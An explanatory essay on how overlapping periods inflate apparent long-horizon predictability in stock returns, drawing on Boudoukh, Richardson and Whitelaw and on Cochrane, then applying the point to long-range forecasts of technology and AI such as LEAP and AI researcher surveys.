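Measures such as the dividend yield (a year's dividends divided by the share price) explained very little of the next year's stock return but quite a lot of the return over the next five years. Economists once thought this was good evidence that returns were easier to predict over long periods than short ones. *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (2008), by Jacob Boudoukh, Matthew Richardson and Robert Whitelaw, argued that the same pattern would appear even if nobody could predict returns at all.

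Researchers get long-range results from a short history by using overlapping periods. Fifty years of data contain only ten separate five-year periods. Starting a new period every year gives 46, but each shares four of its five years with the next, so a crash in 1987 counts in five of them.

Suppose returns are pure chance, but in these 50 years the dividend yield happened to be a little higher before good years, so that it seems to explain 4% of the variation in one-year returns. The yield changes slowly, so a high yield this year usually means a high one next year too. Over five years the lucky effect therefore adds up almost five times. The random ups and downs partly cancel, and their standard deviation grows only by √5, or about 2.2 times. The share of variation explained depends on the square of the effect divided by the square of the standard deviation, so it rises from 4% to:

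4% × 5² / 5 = 20%

The dividend yield now seems five times as informative, though it never contained any information. An ordinary statistical test can make this look convincing:

| Data | Share explained | Number of periods | How often luck alone would do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year returns | 4% | 50 | 16% |
| Five-year returns, with overlaps ignored | 20% | 46 | 0.2% |
| Five-year returns, separate periods only | 20% | 10 | 20% |

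Only the middle row looks like a discovery, and it relies on counting the same years several times. Boudoukh and colleagues calculated that if returns are unpredictable, the one-year and five-year estimates from the dividend yield have a correlation of 94%, so the five-year test nearly repeats the one-year test with larger numbers.

John Cochrane replied to sceptics the same year in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*. He argued that if dividend yields vary, a high yield must come before either higher returns or slower dividend growth. The data showed no sign of slower dividend growth, which he took as strong evidence of higher returns. His argument is about whether returns are predictable at all, and it doesn't support the idea that a larger explained share at five years is separate, stronger evidence.

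Long-range forecasts of politics and technology overlap in much the same way. Tetlock's 25-year periods starting in 1988 and 1997 have 16 years in common, so one unusual event could affect both. A study of 25-year technology forecasts since 1950 can cover only three separate periods, however many predictions it includes. The recent AI results have the same problem. Todd's list of forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress covers mathematics, programming and revenue, but a single acceleration in AI may explain nearly all the errors.

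### No fair comparison for AI yet

No dataset compares near-term and long-range forecasts about AI on the same terms. In a review of the field for RAND, Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among its main weaknesses. The term "long-range forecast" has no agreed definition, but EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* notes that some people require a horizon of at least ten years. By that standard, no long-range forecast from the tournament or LEAP has come due, because the tournament began in 2022 and LEAP in 2025.

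A proper test would have the same people give probabilities on the same questions for several target dates, and would compare their forecasts with a simple baseline at each date. LEAP's question about the prize problems has the right form, since panellists gave probabilities for 2027, 2030 and 2040. A few hundred questions like it would help, if their subjects varied enough that one surprise couldn't decide them all.

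For now, researchers can see only how steady the long-range forecasts are. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The forecast for automating all jobs moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so the large gap between the two dates suggests that many people's answers depend on how the question is put.

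Forecasts about the size of AI's effects have moved less. LEAP asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months of fast progress, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for when was 2050, but with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065.

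People's views therefore seem steadier on how important AI will become than on when. This is partly because the scale is coarse, so a forecaster can change their mind a good deal without moving a whole point. A steady forecast also isn't necessarily accurate. The superforecasters' average on the same scale rose by 0.39, twice as much as the experts', and nobody will know until 2040 which group should have moved further.
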